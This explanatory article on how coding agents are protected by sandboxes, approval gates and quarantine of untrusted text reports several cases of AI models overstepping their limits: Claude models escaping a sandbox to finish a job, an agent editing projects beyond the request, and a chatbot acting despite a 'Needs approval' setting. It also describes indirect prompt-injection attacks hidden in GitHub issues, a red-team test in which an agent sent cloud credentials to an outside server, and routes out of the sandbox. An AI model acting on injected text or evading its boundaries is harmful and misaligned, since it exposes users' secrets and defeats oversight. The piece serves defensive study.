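# Sandboxes, human approval and the quarantine of untrusted text in coding agents

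## How a coding agent comes to act on a stranger's text

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, running commands and calling other tools in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent looks through the project, changes the code and checks the result. As it works, it reads a lot of text that other people wrote, such as bug reports, comments, documentation and web pages. Strangers can write much of this text, and a few of them put instructions for the agent in it.

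Developers rely on three main controls against this. A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach. An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Quarantine splits the work between a component that reads untrusted text but cannot act and one that can act but has only restricted access to that text. Vendors often combine controls. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes overlapping protections that include monitors, a request for the user's approval before ChatGPT opens certain links, and sandboxing when the company's tools run code. Every control also has drawbacks for the agent or its user, and the people who build and study these systems disagree about which one to rely on most.

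### From request to action

The model in a coding agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the agent's actions and enforces rules on them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle between model and harness in Codex.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. It generates more tokens, which form either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call specifies one action for the harness to carry out, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message to the user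 instead of a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If the user writes again, the new prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, then runs the tests again. Each result informs the next step. The agent can also run any command the user could run from the same terminal, including build tools, package managers and version control. A sentence that enters the prompt at one step can therefore influence a command at the next, and the loop by itself doesn't check who wrote that sentence.

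### One stream for data and orders

Untrusted text is text in the agent's input whose author has no authority to instruct the agent. A stranger's bug report is therefore untrusted even if it is careful and accurate. The maintainer, who looks after the project, does have that authority, so their commands are trusted even when badly worded.

Vendors try to convey this difference to the model. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority, so the model has a way to resolve conflicts between them. But the ranked items still reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

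Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

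Language models offer no place to build the same barrier between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", because it predicts a continuation from all the text so far, including both instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data, or mark certain passages as data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. These measures make mistakes less likely, but David C argues that they may never remove the risk in the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection. The post proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone without them may always be able to misdirect.

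Bug reports make the separation harder still. A good one is full of instructions, such as to open a file or change a setting and watch the program crash, and an agent that disregarded every instruction from a stranger could not reproduce the bug. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the general point that retrieved material has to influence the answer, or there would be little value in retrieving it. Influence on the agent's behaviour is therefore no sign that a passage is hostile. The useful test is whether a line serves the task the user set, which depends on the line's meaning and cannot be determined from its syntax.

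### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) steered applications they had no direct access to by planting instructions in material the applications were likely to retrieve. They named this attack indirect prompt injection. The agent reads the attacker's instructions while doing a task for someone else.

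Greshake and colleagues targeted Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, code-completion engines, and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Their demonstrations showed that the attack could work but gave little indication of how often it would. They compared processing text retrieved from outside an application to running a stranger's program, and that comparison has lasted better than their particular examples. Effective mitigations were lacking at the time, and they expected the risk to rise as systems became more autonomous. A coding agent that can use a command line is the kind of system they had in mind.

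For three years there was no good count of how often anyone tried this on the sites where coding agents work. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provided one for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. An issue on GitHub is a report or request that any account holder can file with a public project, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. Nakibly and Babo scanned 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives in full. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 39 were in issues, and 24 were addressed to the project's own agent. The attackers wanted secrets in 19 cases, to use the agent for an unrelated task in 16, and a false verdict, such as wrongly clearing an issue, in eight.

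The count is a minimum, because the search would have missed requests in plain view. It is also better evidence of attempts than of damage. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and no attack worked after they stripped out the hidden comments. But a filter that removes the attacks also removes messages from projects to their own agents, which made up two thirds of the 2,281 pieces of hidden text for AI systems that they confirmed.

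### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, distinguishes three ways a coding agent can do damage, and acting on a stranger's text is one of them.

User misuse is when a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. For example, they might tell it to run a destructive command they don't understand, or to bypass a check they find annoying.

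Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Much of it is overeager action, in which the agent takes harmful or out-of-scope steps on its own while trying to finish a legitimate task. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a job. Better models make fewer plain errors, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so the problem persists.

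External attackers work through tools, files or the network. They use indirect prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the harness and its supporting software.

The division matters because a control can be strong against one source and useless against another. Keeping strangers' text away from the agent does nothing about a careless user or an overeager model, and a permission prompt cannot restrain a user who wants the harmful result. Some real cases also involve more than one source. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, so the attacker's text reached the agent as the user's own input. Any defence that classifies text by who delivered it would have treated that prompt as trusted.

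### A bug report with something extra in it

Suppose a maintainer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported in a public issue. The issue describes the crash accurately, but further down it also contains an unrelated request that the maintainer would refuse if the stranger made it openly. This situation is ordinary. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* uses a question about a specific issue as its example of how outside data enters a prompt.

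With no controls in place, the agent fetches the issue and the harness adds its full text to the prompt. The maintainer's instruction, the description of the crash and the unrelated request are now in one sequence. The model may ignore the unrelated request. If it acts on the request, it produces a tool call in the same format as the calls for the repair, and the harness executes it. The agent's final message may mention only the repair.

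A sandbox would make that tool call fail if the action needed a file or network address outside the boundary, though the model could still produce the call. The sandbox therefore caps the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Egress control, the part of a sandbox that limits where data can go, matters most when the stranger wants to steal secrets. But the agent must be able to edit the project's code to fix the bug, so the sandbox would allow a harmful edit to that code. Some tools may also sit outside the boundary. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the tool Codex uses to run commands, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

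An approval gate would hold the tool call and show the maintainer a permission prompt. A maintainer who expected a small repair and sees an unrelated action has a fair chance of refusing it. That depends on the gate covering the action and on the maintainer reading and understanding the prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove inattention, since most of the actions may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows.

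The timing of human approval also matters. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent delivers its changes as a draft pull request, which a person must review and merge. This review protects the project's main code, but it happens too late to stop the agent from leaking a secret during the run, so GitHub also restricts the agent's internet access.

Under quarantine, a component without tools would read the issue and pass on a description of the crash, perhaps in a fixed format. Another component would make the repair without seeing the stranger's wording, and ideally the unrelated request would never reach it. The description would still derive from untrusted text, however, and a false detail in it could lead to a bad repair. Anthropic also warns that a system may trust such a summary more than it should because one of its own components wrote it. Filters offer partial protection with less overhead. GitHub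 withholds comments by people without write access from its cloud agent and removes hidden comments from issues. It lists no such exclusion for the visible text of an issue that a maintainer assigns to the agent, and that text could contain the stranger's request.

### Which control should carry the weight

Anthropic advises building containment first and steering the model second, arguing that a fixed boundary still holds when every probabilistic defence has failed. Jarmak similarly argues that "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", but also wants a person to approve actions with large effects after seeing the target and the expected consequences. Anthropic also supplements containment with automated review. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where an automated reviewer checks most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

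David C also prefers fixed safeguards to filters, and endorses going further than a general sandbox by reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Applied strictly to the public issue, this rule would protect the project very well, but it would also prevent the repair. A stranger has no right to change the project's code, so the agent would have none while reading the stranger's report. Quarantine designs try to avoid this problem by separating the component that reads the text from the one that acts, but they risk withholding a detail the repair needs.

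The other controls have drawbacks too. A tight sandbox can block a download that the repair depends on, and an approval gate takes the maintainer's time and attention, even for the many actions that are harmless. The disagreement is about which of these drawbacks to accept as routine, and therefore about whether the maintainer's main protection against the line in the issue should be a boundary that limits what the agent can reach, a reviewer who stops the action, or a design in which the component that acts never reads the line.

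## The case for asking a person before consequential actions

A sandbox enforces the same limits whatever the user asked for, but a person can check a proposed action against the request. In the running example, only the maintainer knows that the job was to fix one crash and nothing else. If the agent proposes something unrelated to the crash, the maintainer can notice the mismatch without knowing about prompt injection or where the idea came from.

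A rule written in advance is a poor way to decide whether an agent should take a consequential action, because the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The policy blocks a user who books through a specialist travel service, and it is too loose for a user who never wants to share the details. Many actions in software also depend on the task. For example, publishing a package is the normal last step of a release, but it would be alarming in the middle of a bug fix.

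If a key leaks or a release breaks, the maintainer has to explain it to the project's users, which is another good reason to let the maintainer decide. Claude Code already assigns responsibility this way. The first time a user starts an interactive session with permission prompts switched off, the user must accept responsibility in a dialog for whatever the agent does without those checks, and the program exits if they decline. Approval prompts therefore need to be clear, because it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no way to understand.

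The argument also assumes that the user can understand the request. Anthropic considers human approval workable in Claude Code only because the average user is a developer, who can read shell commands and already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. For Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, the company chose a fixed boundary because it doesn't expect those users to judge a shell command. Coding agents are therefore the most favourable setting for human approval, though how often developers catch dangerous requests needs to be measured.

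### How the harness decides whether to ask

Claude Code users can write allow rules, which let matching actions run without a prompt, ask rules, which always prompt the user, and deny rules, which block the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a user denies every command that controls their Amazon cloud account, a narrower rule that allows one harmless listing command has no effect.

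According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex applies the most restrictive rule that matches a command, so "forbidden" overrides "prompt" and "prompt" overrides "allow". These rules cover commands that run outside the Codex sandbox, so a careless "allow" rule lets a command run without the sandbox or an approval prompt.

In Claude Code, a deny rule set by the company, the user or the project overrides allow rules at every other level. This makes exceptions awkward to write, but it lets a company forbid something without checking every project for an allow rule that might undo the ban. The one gap is that, in some setups, an extension the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refused.

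Shell commands need extra care because one line can contain several of them. Claude Code and Codex both try to split the line and check each part separately, so permission to run a harmless first command doesn't extend to a destructive second one. When Claude Code can't fully analyse a line, it prompts the user. When a script uses more complicated shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script, so a rule that allows one command inside it doesn't approve the rest.

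The harness, not the model, enforces all of this. A sentence in a bug report may change what the agent tries to do, but it can't turn an ask rule into an allow rule. An agent that could freely edit its own settings might make that change, however, so both products restrict such edits. Claude Code ignores ordinary allow rules for writes to a list of protected files and folders, including its own configuration, and Codex keeps its configuration folder read-only inside the workspace.

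Command rules are useful for choosing which ordinary actions need a person's approval, but they are a poor way to stop a determined attacker. They match the text of a command, and the same program can often be run with a differently written command. Anthropic warns that an ask or deny rule for a command isn't a security boundary around the program, and recommends sandboxing where a limit has to hold.

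### How far a yes reaches

When Claude Code asks for permission, the user can approve just that action or choose a broader option that also covers later ones. For a shell command, the broader approval applies to every future session in the same repository, while for a file edit it lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code omits the broader options when the prompt can't show everything they would allow. Codex saves an approved command in the user's own rules, so the approval can apply in other projects too. Codex may also suggest how broad the rule should be, and OpenAI tells users to check that suggestion carefully before accepting it.

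Approving an action once and saving the approval for later use look alike on the screen but have very different consequences. Someone who approves a single action can see what they are judging. If they save the approval, they are also predicting that every later match will be acceptable, including matches prompted by untrusted text.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts. A user can unblock an action by approving it in conversation, but the message must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. To approve a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, the user must name the branch. By default, the approval covers one action, so a later force push needs its own approval.

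The broadest approval a person gives comes before the agent has done anything, when they decide whether to trust a project folder. The folder can contain settings for the agent, written by whoever wrote the project. If Claude Code applied them automatically, a stranger could give the agent permissions through a repository. So in an interactive session, it first shows a dialog where the user can confirm that they trust the folder, with a list of the allow rules and extra directories the project would add. The project's deny and ask rules don't need consent, because they can only restrict the agent. Codex also loads a project's rules only after the user trusts the project's configuration, and depending on the setup it may stay read-only until then.

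The trust dialog can't protect the user from project code that runs before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed material from a folder before the user had agreed to trust it. The company fixed them by delaying the processing until the user accepts. Claude Code also never shows the dialog in a non-interactive run, such as an automated job on a server, so whoever sets up the job has to decide beforehand what the project's files may do.

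### Writes, commands and network access

At launch, Claude Code let the agent read freely but required approval for file changes, shell commands and network access. Its Manual mode, no longer the default, still works much like this. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a looser arrangement for Codex, in which the agent works freely inside its sandbox and the harness requests approval when an action would go beyond it.

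| Action | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex with its usual preset |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file in the project | Asks | Runs |
| Run the project's tests | Asks | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Edit a file outside the project | Asks | Asks |
| Reach the network from a command | Asks | Asks |

Users can change which actions need their approval. OpenAI offers a stricter policy for Codex that prompts the user before any command outside a trusted set, and another that never prompts. In Claude Code, an ask rule for a particular command produces a prompt even in auto mode, so a maintainer can leave routine decisions to the automated reviewer and still be asked before every push.

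Coding agents can usually read files without asking for approval. A read changes nothing that would need undoing, and an agent may read dozens of files before its first edit. Asking about each one would make it hard to notice the few prompts that deserve attention. A leak also requires a second step that sends the data somewhere, and an approval requirement for network access may catch that step.

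Reading can also do harm, because it can bring a stranger's instructions into the prompt, and any password the agent reads stays in the prompt from then on. Agents are therefore usually allowed to read without approval only inside the project. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before its file tools read anything outside the folder where the session started, and users can add deny rules for files that hold secrets.

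Approval prompts for connected services are less dependable. Codex always asks before calling an outside tool labeled "destructive", but that label comes from the tool itself. Approval also doesn't limit what an action can do once it runs. Anthropic points out that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can.

### What practitioners weigh

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people who use coding agents at work make permission decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and built a survey from the recurring answers. The survey drew 115 valid responses, and 107 of those respondents went on to the questions about permissions.

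The case for human approval relies on people judging both the kind of action and its setting, as respondents did here. Almost all (98.1 percent) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Around four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or when the access had clear bounds. But 69.2 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67.3 percent were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee would "probably decline" anything that seemed unrelated to the job.

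Some limits were firm:

- 61.7 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 58.9 percent would never give it access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1 percent would never grant administrator rights over the machine.
- 23.4 percent would never let it delete anything.

Roughly a quarter of respondents refuse outright to let an agent delete things, while most of the others are cautious about it, so no single default for deletion would suit everyone. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand.

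The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, and did not observe them answering real prompts. Only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. The firm limits participants reported are better evidence of what they want an approval step to protect than of what they would refuse when busy.

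Based on these results, Salerno and colleagues advise companies that build permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Someone who has clicked "allow" thirty times may trust the action, or may be tired or late for a deadline, and the clicks look identical in a log. A system that learns from them could turn approvals given out of fatigue into standing permissions. This is a serious objection to some of the research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, two of which update a user's permissions from past choices and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the update.

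The advice also distinguishes what an agent is permitted to do from what the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Its permissions covered all those edits, so a gate that checks only permissions would have allowed them. A person who saw them in time could have objected.

Refusals raise a related problem. An interviewee debugging with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, such as finishing the job without a secret it first asked for. But a user who refuses a request may also object to the whole plan. Salerno and colleagues distinguish forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding any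 action that needs the password, and they want tools to let users express either.

In Claude Code, a user can attach a comment to a refusal, and the agent receives it as the reason and continues. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent's turn. The comment is still only an instruction to the model, which may apply it too narrowly. In auto mode, the automated reviewer also treats a limit the user states in conversation as grounds for blocking, but that limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee, although deny rules are better suited to describing commands than plans.

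### Constant prompts or unseen decisions

Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents, which they tried out in May and June 2026, with 21 research proposals for letting individual users control an agent's permissions. The five were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots on the web, the Claude Cowork and Codex desktop apps, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Claude Code wasn't among them, so the results apply only indirectly to coding agents that run in a terminal.

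Only three of the 21 proposals depend on a person to judge actions as they come up. Most try to avoid asking the user, for example by turning a plain-language policy into rules that software can enforce. By contrast, four of the five products relied on asking the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action with a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to switch this off or to approve anything in advance.

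When the products didn't ask, they tended to give the user very little control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but with it on, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and a log entry recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model had made that decision. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. Claude Cowork users couldn't withdraw a folder permission from an old session, and the session still had access to the folder if someone reopened it.

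A user had to choose between answering frequent prompts and accepting decisions that a model made without showing them. The companies don't publish how their systems work, and the products change quickly, so individual findings may already be out of date, but the choice users face is harder to dismiss. Michael and Roesner see the same pattern in Claude Code, where the main alternative to frequent prompts is an automated reviewer.

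In coding agents, the objection that automated approval is opaque is stronger than the objection that it takes control away from users. A Claude Code user can switch auto mode off, keep prompts for chosen commands, and change rules while the agent is working, with the new rules applying from its next tool call. By contrast, only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission. But a Claude Code user still can't know in advance how the automated reviewer will judge an unfamiliar action, and a person who understands the task has an advantage in judging such actions.

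### What the maintainer needs to see

The extra line in the bug report could lead the agent to propose sending an outside address a settings file that contains an access key, a few minutes after asking to run the project's tests. The maintainer may see each request as a line of shell text above the same buttons. To tell them apart reliably, the maintainer needs four pieces of information.

| | Running the tests | Sending the settings file |
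|---|---|---|
| Effect | Runs the project's own code and reports failures | Copies a file that contains a key |
| Destination | Stays on this machine | An outside address that the project has never used |
| Reversibility | Usually leaves little to undo | Nobody can recall the copy, so the maintainer would have to replace the key |
| Relation to the task | Checks whether the crash is gone | Does nothing to fix the crash |

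Current prompts supply some of this. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description and the exact command, which is enough for the tests. For the settings file, the command might show the effect and destination, but the maintainer would have to find them in the syntax and remember what the file contains. The example doesn't show whether the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues would add that, along with the means of recovery, and would keep stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Deleting a file that version control can restore would then look different from deleting the only copy.

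The hardest thing to convey in an approval prompt is how the action relates to the task. The agent can explain, but if the stranger's line has influenced the agent, it may have influenced the explanation too. The maintainer can judge the action better by comparing it with their own request to fix the crash. That request gives no reason to send a settings file to an unknown address, however the agent describes it.

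The comparison works less well when the harmful action resembles the task. Suppose the stranger's text leads the agent to write a repair that also weakens a security check. The prompt will show an edit to the right file on the maintainer's own machine. Version control can reverse the edit, and it appears to address the crash, so all four answers would favour approval. The maintainer would have to read the code to find the problem.

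## The case for a fixed boundary around execution

Suppose the maintainer has set up the agent so that its commands can reach only a short list of internet addresses. A command that tries to send the settings file to the stranger then fails, even if the maintainer approved it without reading it. People who favour this control want the harness to limit what the agent can do, so that safety doesn't depend on anyone judging each action correctly.

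A sandbox also acts later than an approval gate. Claude Code checks a command's text against its permission rules before the command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running program. Anthropic points out that the sandbox's limits therefore hold whatever the model chose to run, even if an approved command does more than its name suggests. For example, the command to run a project's tests is short and familiar, but it executes whatever code the contributors put in the tests, which the person approving it may never have read.

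An internal exercise at Anthropic supports the same view. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt that asked Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the agent, because the instruction came from the user. The exercise tested only one prompt, so it can't show how often agents comply with such requests in general. But an employee who had already agreed to run the prompt might well have approved each step too.

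In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls approving every action by hand "a terrible way to work" and prefers "a protection that doesn't depend on any model's judgment". Somebody still has to decide which folders and network addresses the agent needs, but they can do it once, before the agent has read any untrusted text, and a company's security staff can do it for everyone.

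### How a command runs inside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and is off until the user switches it on. After that, a command such as running the tests goes through these steps:

1. The model asks for the command. The harness, which stays outside the sandbox with the user's full access, decides whether the command has to run inside.
2. The harness starts the command under a tool that restricts it. On macOS this is Seatbelt, a part of the operating system that applies a profile of permissions to a program. On Linux it is bubblewrap, which gives a program its own restricted view of the machine's files and network.
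3. The operating system checks each attempt to change a file. By default it allows changes in the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added, and refuses them elsewhere.
4. Any other program that the command starts inherits the same limits.
5. The command has no direct route to the internet. It can only contact a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
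6. The proxy compares the name of the requested site with a list, which starts empty, and connects the command if it finds a match. Otherwise the command normally waits for a decision from the user or an automated reviewer. A stricter setting refuses without asking.

Processes started inside a sandbox inherit its restrictions, so the boundary also limits code that nobody has read. A test suite may start a compiler, a database and dozens of scripts, none of which appear in the original command. Inside the sandbox, none of them has more access than that command.

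The network limit also errs on the side of blocking connections. Most database drivers and some other tools try to connect directly instead of through the proxy. The Linux sandbox has no connection to the user's network, and Seatbelt blocks the attempt on macOS, so these tools can't connect even to a site on the list.

Some files in the working folder stay read-only. They include Claude Code's own settings, the command line's startup files and the scripts that version control runs automatically. The only way to remove this protection is to switch off the file limits altogether.

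### Fewer prompts, and who can grant an exception

Because the boundary limits what sandboxed commands can do, Claude Code can run most of them without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use.

The figure measures interruptions, and it is good evidence that most of what Anthropic's staff ask the agent to do fits inside the boundary. It doesn't measure attacks stopped or harmful actions prevented, and a sandbox with far too generous limits would cut prompts even more. Anthropic doesn't report the number of users or sessions, or whether staff read the remaining prompts more carefully. A project whose tests contact many outside services would probably see a smaller drop in prompts.

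The boundary in Claude Code is also less fixed than the argument for it requires, because the agent may ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The user decides in Manual mode, and the automated reviewer decides in auto mode. If the user has turned off permission prompts, the command runs outside with no check. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the second attempt, so a rule someone wrote to avoid a prompt can let the command leave the sandbox.

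Other defaults are just as lenient. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. A project's own settings can also loosen the sandbox in several ways, unless the user or an administrator has locked it. A maintainer who wants a boundary that nobody can bypass by persuasion therefore has to change separate settings to forbid the second attempt, to stop Claude Code from starting without its sandbox, and to refuse unlisted sites without asking.

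Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can get the process outside the sandbox to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork avoided this problem by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine because any fault in starting the machine had made the product unusable, but the code the agent runs stayed inside.

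### Why file limits and network limits need each other

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of such files to protect, so the user has to name them. Until then, a command can read these secrets, and the network limit is what stops it from sending them off the computer.

The network limits depend in turn on the file limits. A command that can write anywhere could alter a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox with unrestricted network access. Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic recommends this only for work the user trusts not to widen its own access. Claude Code ignores this setting when it comes from a project's files, so a stranger's project can't switch off the file limits.

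In the running example, the settings file sits inside the project, where the agent needs to read and write. Unless the maintainer had blocked that file specifically, file limits would do little to protect it, and the network limit would have to stop the leak. If the stranger had instead asked for a change to the maintainer's startup files, the file limit would have blocked it and the network limit would not have mattered.

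### Keeping credentials outside

A stronger way to protect a secret is to keep it outside the boundary. Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's infrastructure, does this with the maintainer's GitHub credentials. The agent needs them to upload its repair, and a thief could use them to alter the maintainer's projects.

The real GitHub credential stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers. Inside the virtual machine, the version-control program git holds a substitute of limited scope. When the agent uploads a change, git sends the substitute to a proxy outside the machine. The proxy verifies it, swaps it for the real credential on Anthropic's servers and forwards the request to GitHub. An attacker who took over everything inside the machine would find only the substitute.

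The proxy's documented check on uploads has loosened since the launch. The original announcement gave the example of a check that the agent uploads only to the branch (line of development) set for the session, and InfoQ (2025) repeated it. According to the current documentation, the proxy refuses to delete branches and limits requests through GitHub's programming interface to the session's repositories. But Anthropic now notes that the proxy doesn't limit which branches an upload can update, so users have to set protection rules on GitHub for that. An agent that follows the stranger's line therefore can't steal the credential, but it could use it to overwrite work on an unprotected branch.

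The same approach works for other services. A user can store a key, and a proxy adds it to requests for chosen sites after the requests leave the virtual machine. On a user's own computer, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a password or key, and its proxy substitutes the real value in outgoing requests. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which it doesn't do by default.

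OpenAI's hosted version of Codex makes a project's secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work. This prevents the agent from misusing the secrets, but also from calling services that require them.

### Commands, containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's built-in sandbox encloses only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do the servers that supply extra tools. Permission rules govern the file and web tools instead, so blocking a file for sandboxed commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore describes this sandbox as insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends a boundary around the whole agent.

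One option is to run all of Claude Code under the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits. The others differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system that every program relies on to open files and make network connections. A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel. gVisor handles most of a container's requests before they reach that kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, under a program called a hypervisor.

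| | What it encloses | What still runs on the host | What a failure could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around single commands | Shell commands and the programs they start | The harness, its file and web tools, and local tool servers | The whole machine, through a flaw in the shared kernel |
| Container | The whole agent and its tools, if the user puts them there | The shared kernel and the network proxy | The whole machine, through a flaw in the shared kernel or a careless configuration |
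| gVisor | The same as a container | gVisor itself, the real kernel behind it, and the proxy | gVisor first, and from there only limited access to the real kernel |
| Full virtual machine | A complete operating system with the agent or its commands inside | The hypervisor and the proxy | The virtual machine only, unless the flaw is in the hypervisor or the hardware it imitates |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a virtual machine as the strongest isolation. But Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives gVisor and virtual machines the same top rating if set up correctly, and warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer. gVisor barely slows pure computation, but work that constantly opens and closes files, as software builds often do, can run 10 to 200 times slower.

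The rating for ordinary containers depends on their setup. Anthropic's hardened example removes system privileges, makes the container's own files read-only and blocks network access except through a proxy. A container with a credentials folder attached would offer much less protection. OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project could send out anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials.

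### Defaults at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The three companies use much of the same technology, but their default protections are quite different. The first row of this table shows whether commands on the user's own machine run in a sandbox by default, and the other rows describe the sandbox when it is on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at the start | Off | On | Off |
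| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, including temporary folders | The project folder |
| Network access | Through the proxy, with a decision on each new site | Off | Open under the default macOS profile |
| On Windows itself | No sandbox | Its own sandbox | Its own sandbox |

Codex has the strictest starting point. Like Claude Code, it relies on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, and on Linux it adds seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel. But according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access to it. Limiting them to chosen sites requires a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. OpenAI is more careful in its own use of Codex, with a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

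By default, the Codex sandbox doesn't cover the servers that supply extra tools, but users can put some of them under it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example.

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the terminal. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists six Seatbelt profiles. The default profile restricts where commands can write but allows broad reading and open network access. It would protect the maintainer's other files from damage but would not prevent the settings file from being sent elsewhere. Stricter profiles restrict reading or send traffic through a proxy. Users can also choose containers or, on Linux, gVisor, which Google ranks as its strongest isolation option.

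Google's Gemini CLI grants narrower sandbox exceptions than Anthropic's Claude Code. When a command needs more access, Gemini CLI shows the user the folders or network access required, and approval adds only those permissions for that run. When Claude Code retries a command outside the sandbox, the command runs with none of the sandbox's limits.

All of this comes from the companies' own documentation. Willison has complained that makers of sandboxes seldom document them well enough for him to know how far to trust them, though he called Anthropic's account of its containment "fantastic". A detailed account makes a design easier to check, but it is not an outside test.

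### Separating the agent from its commands

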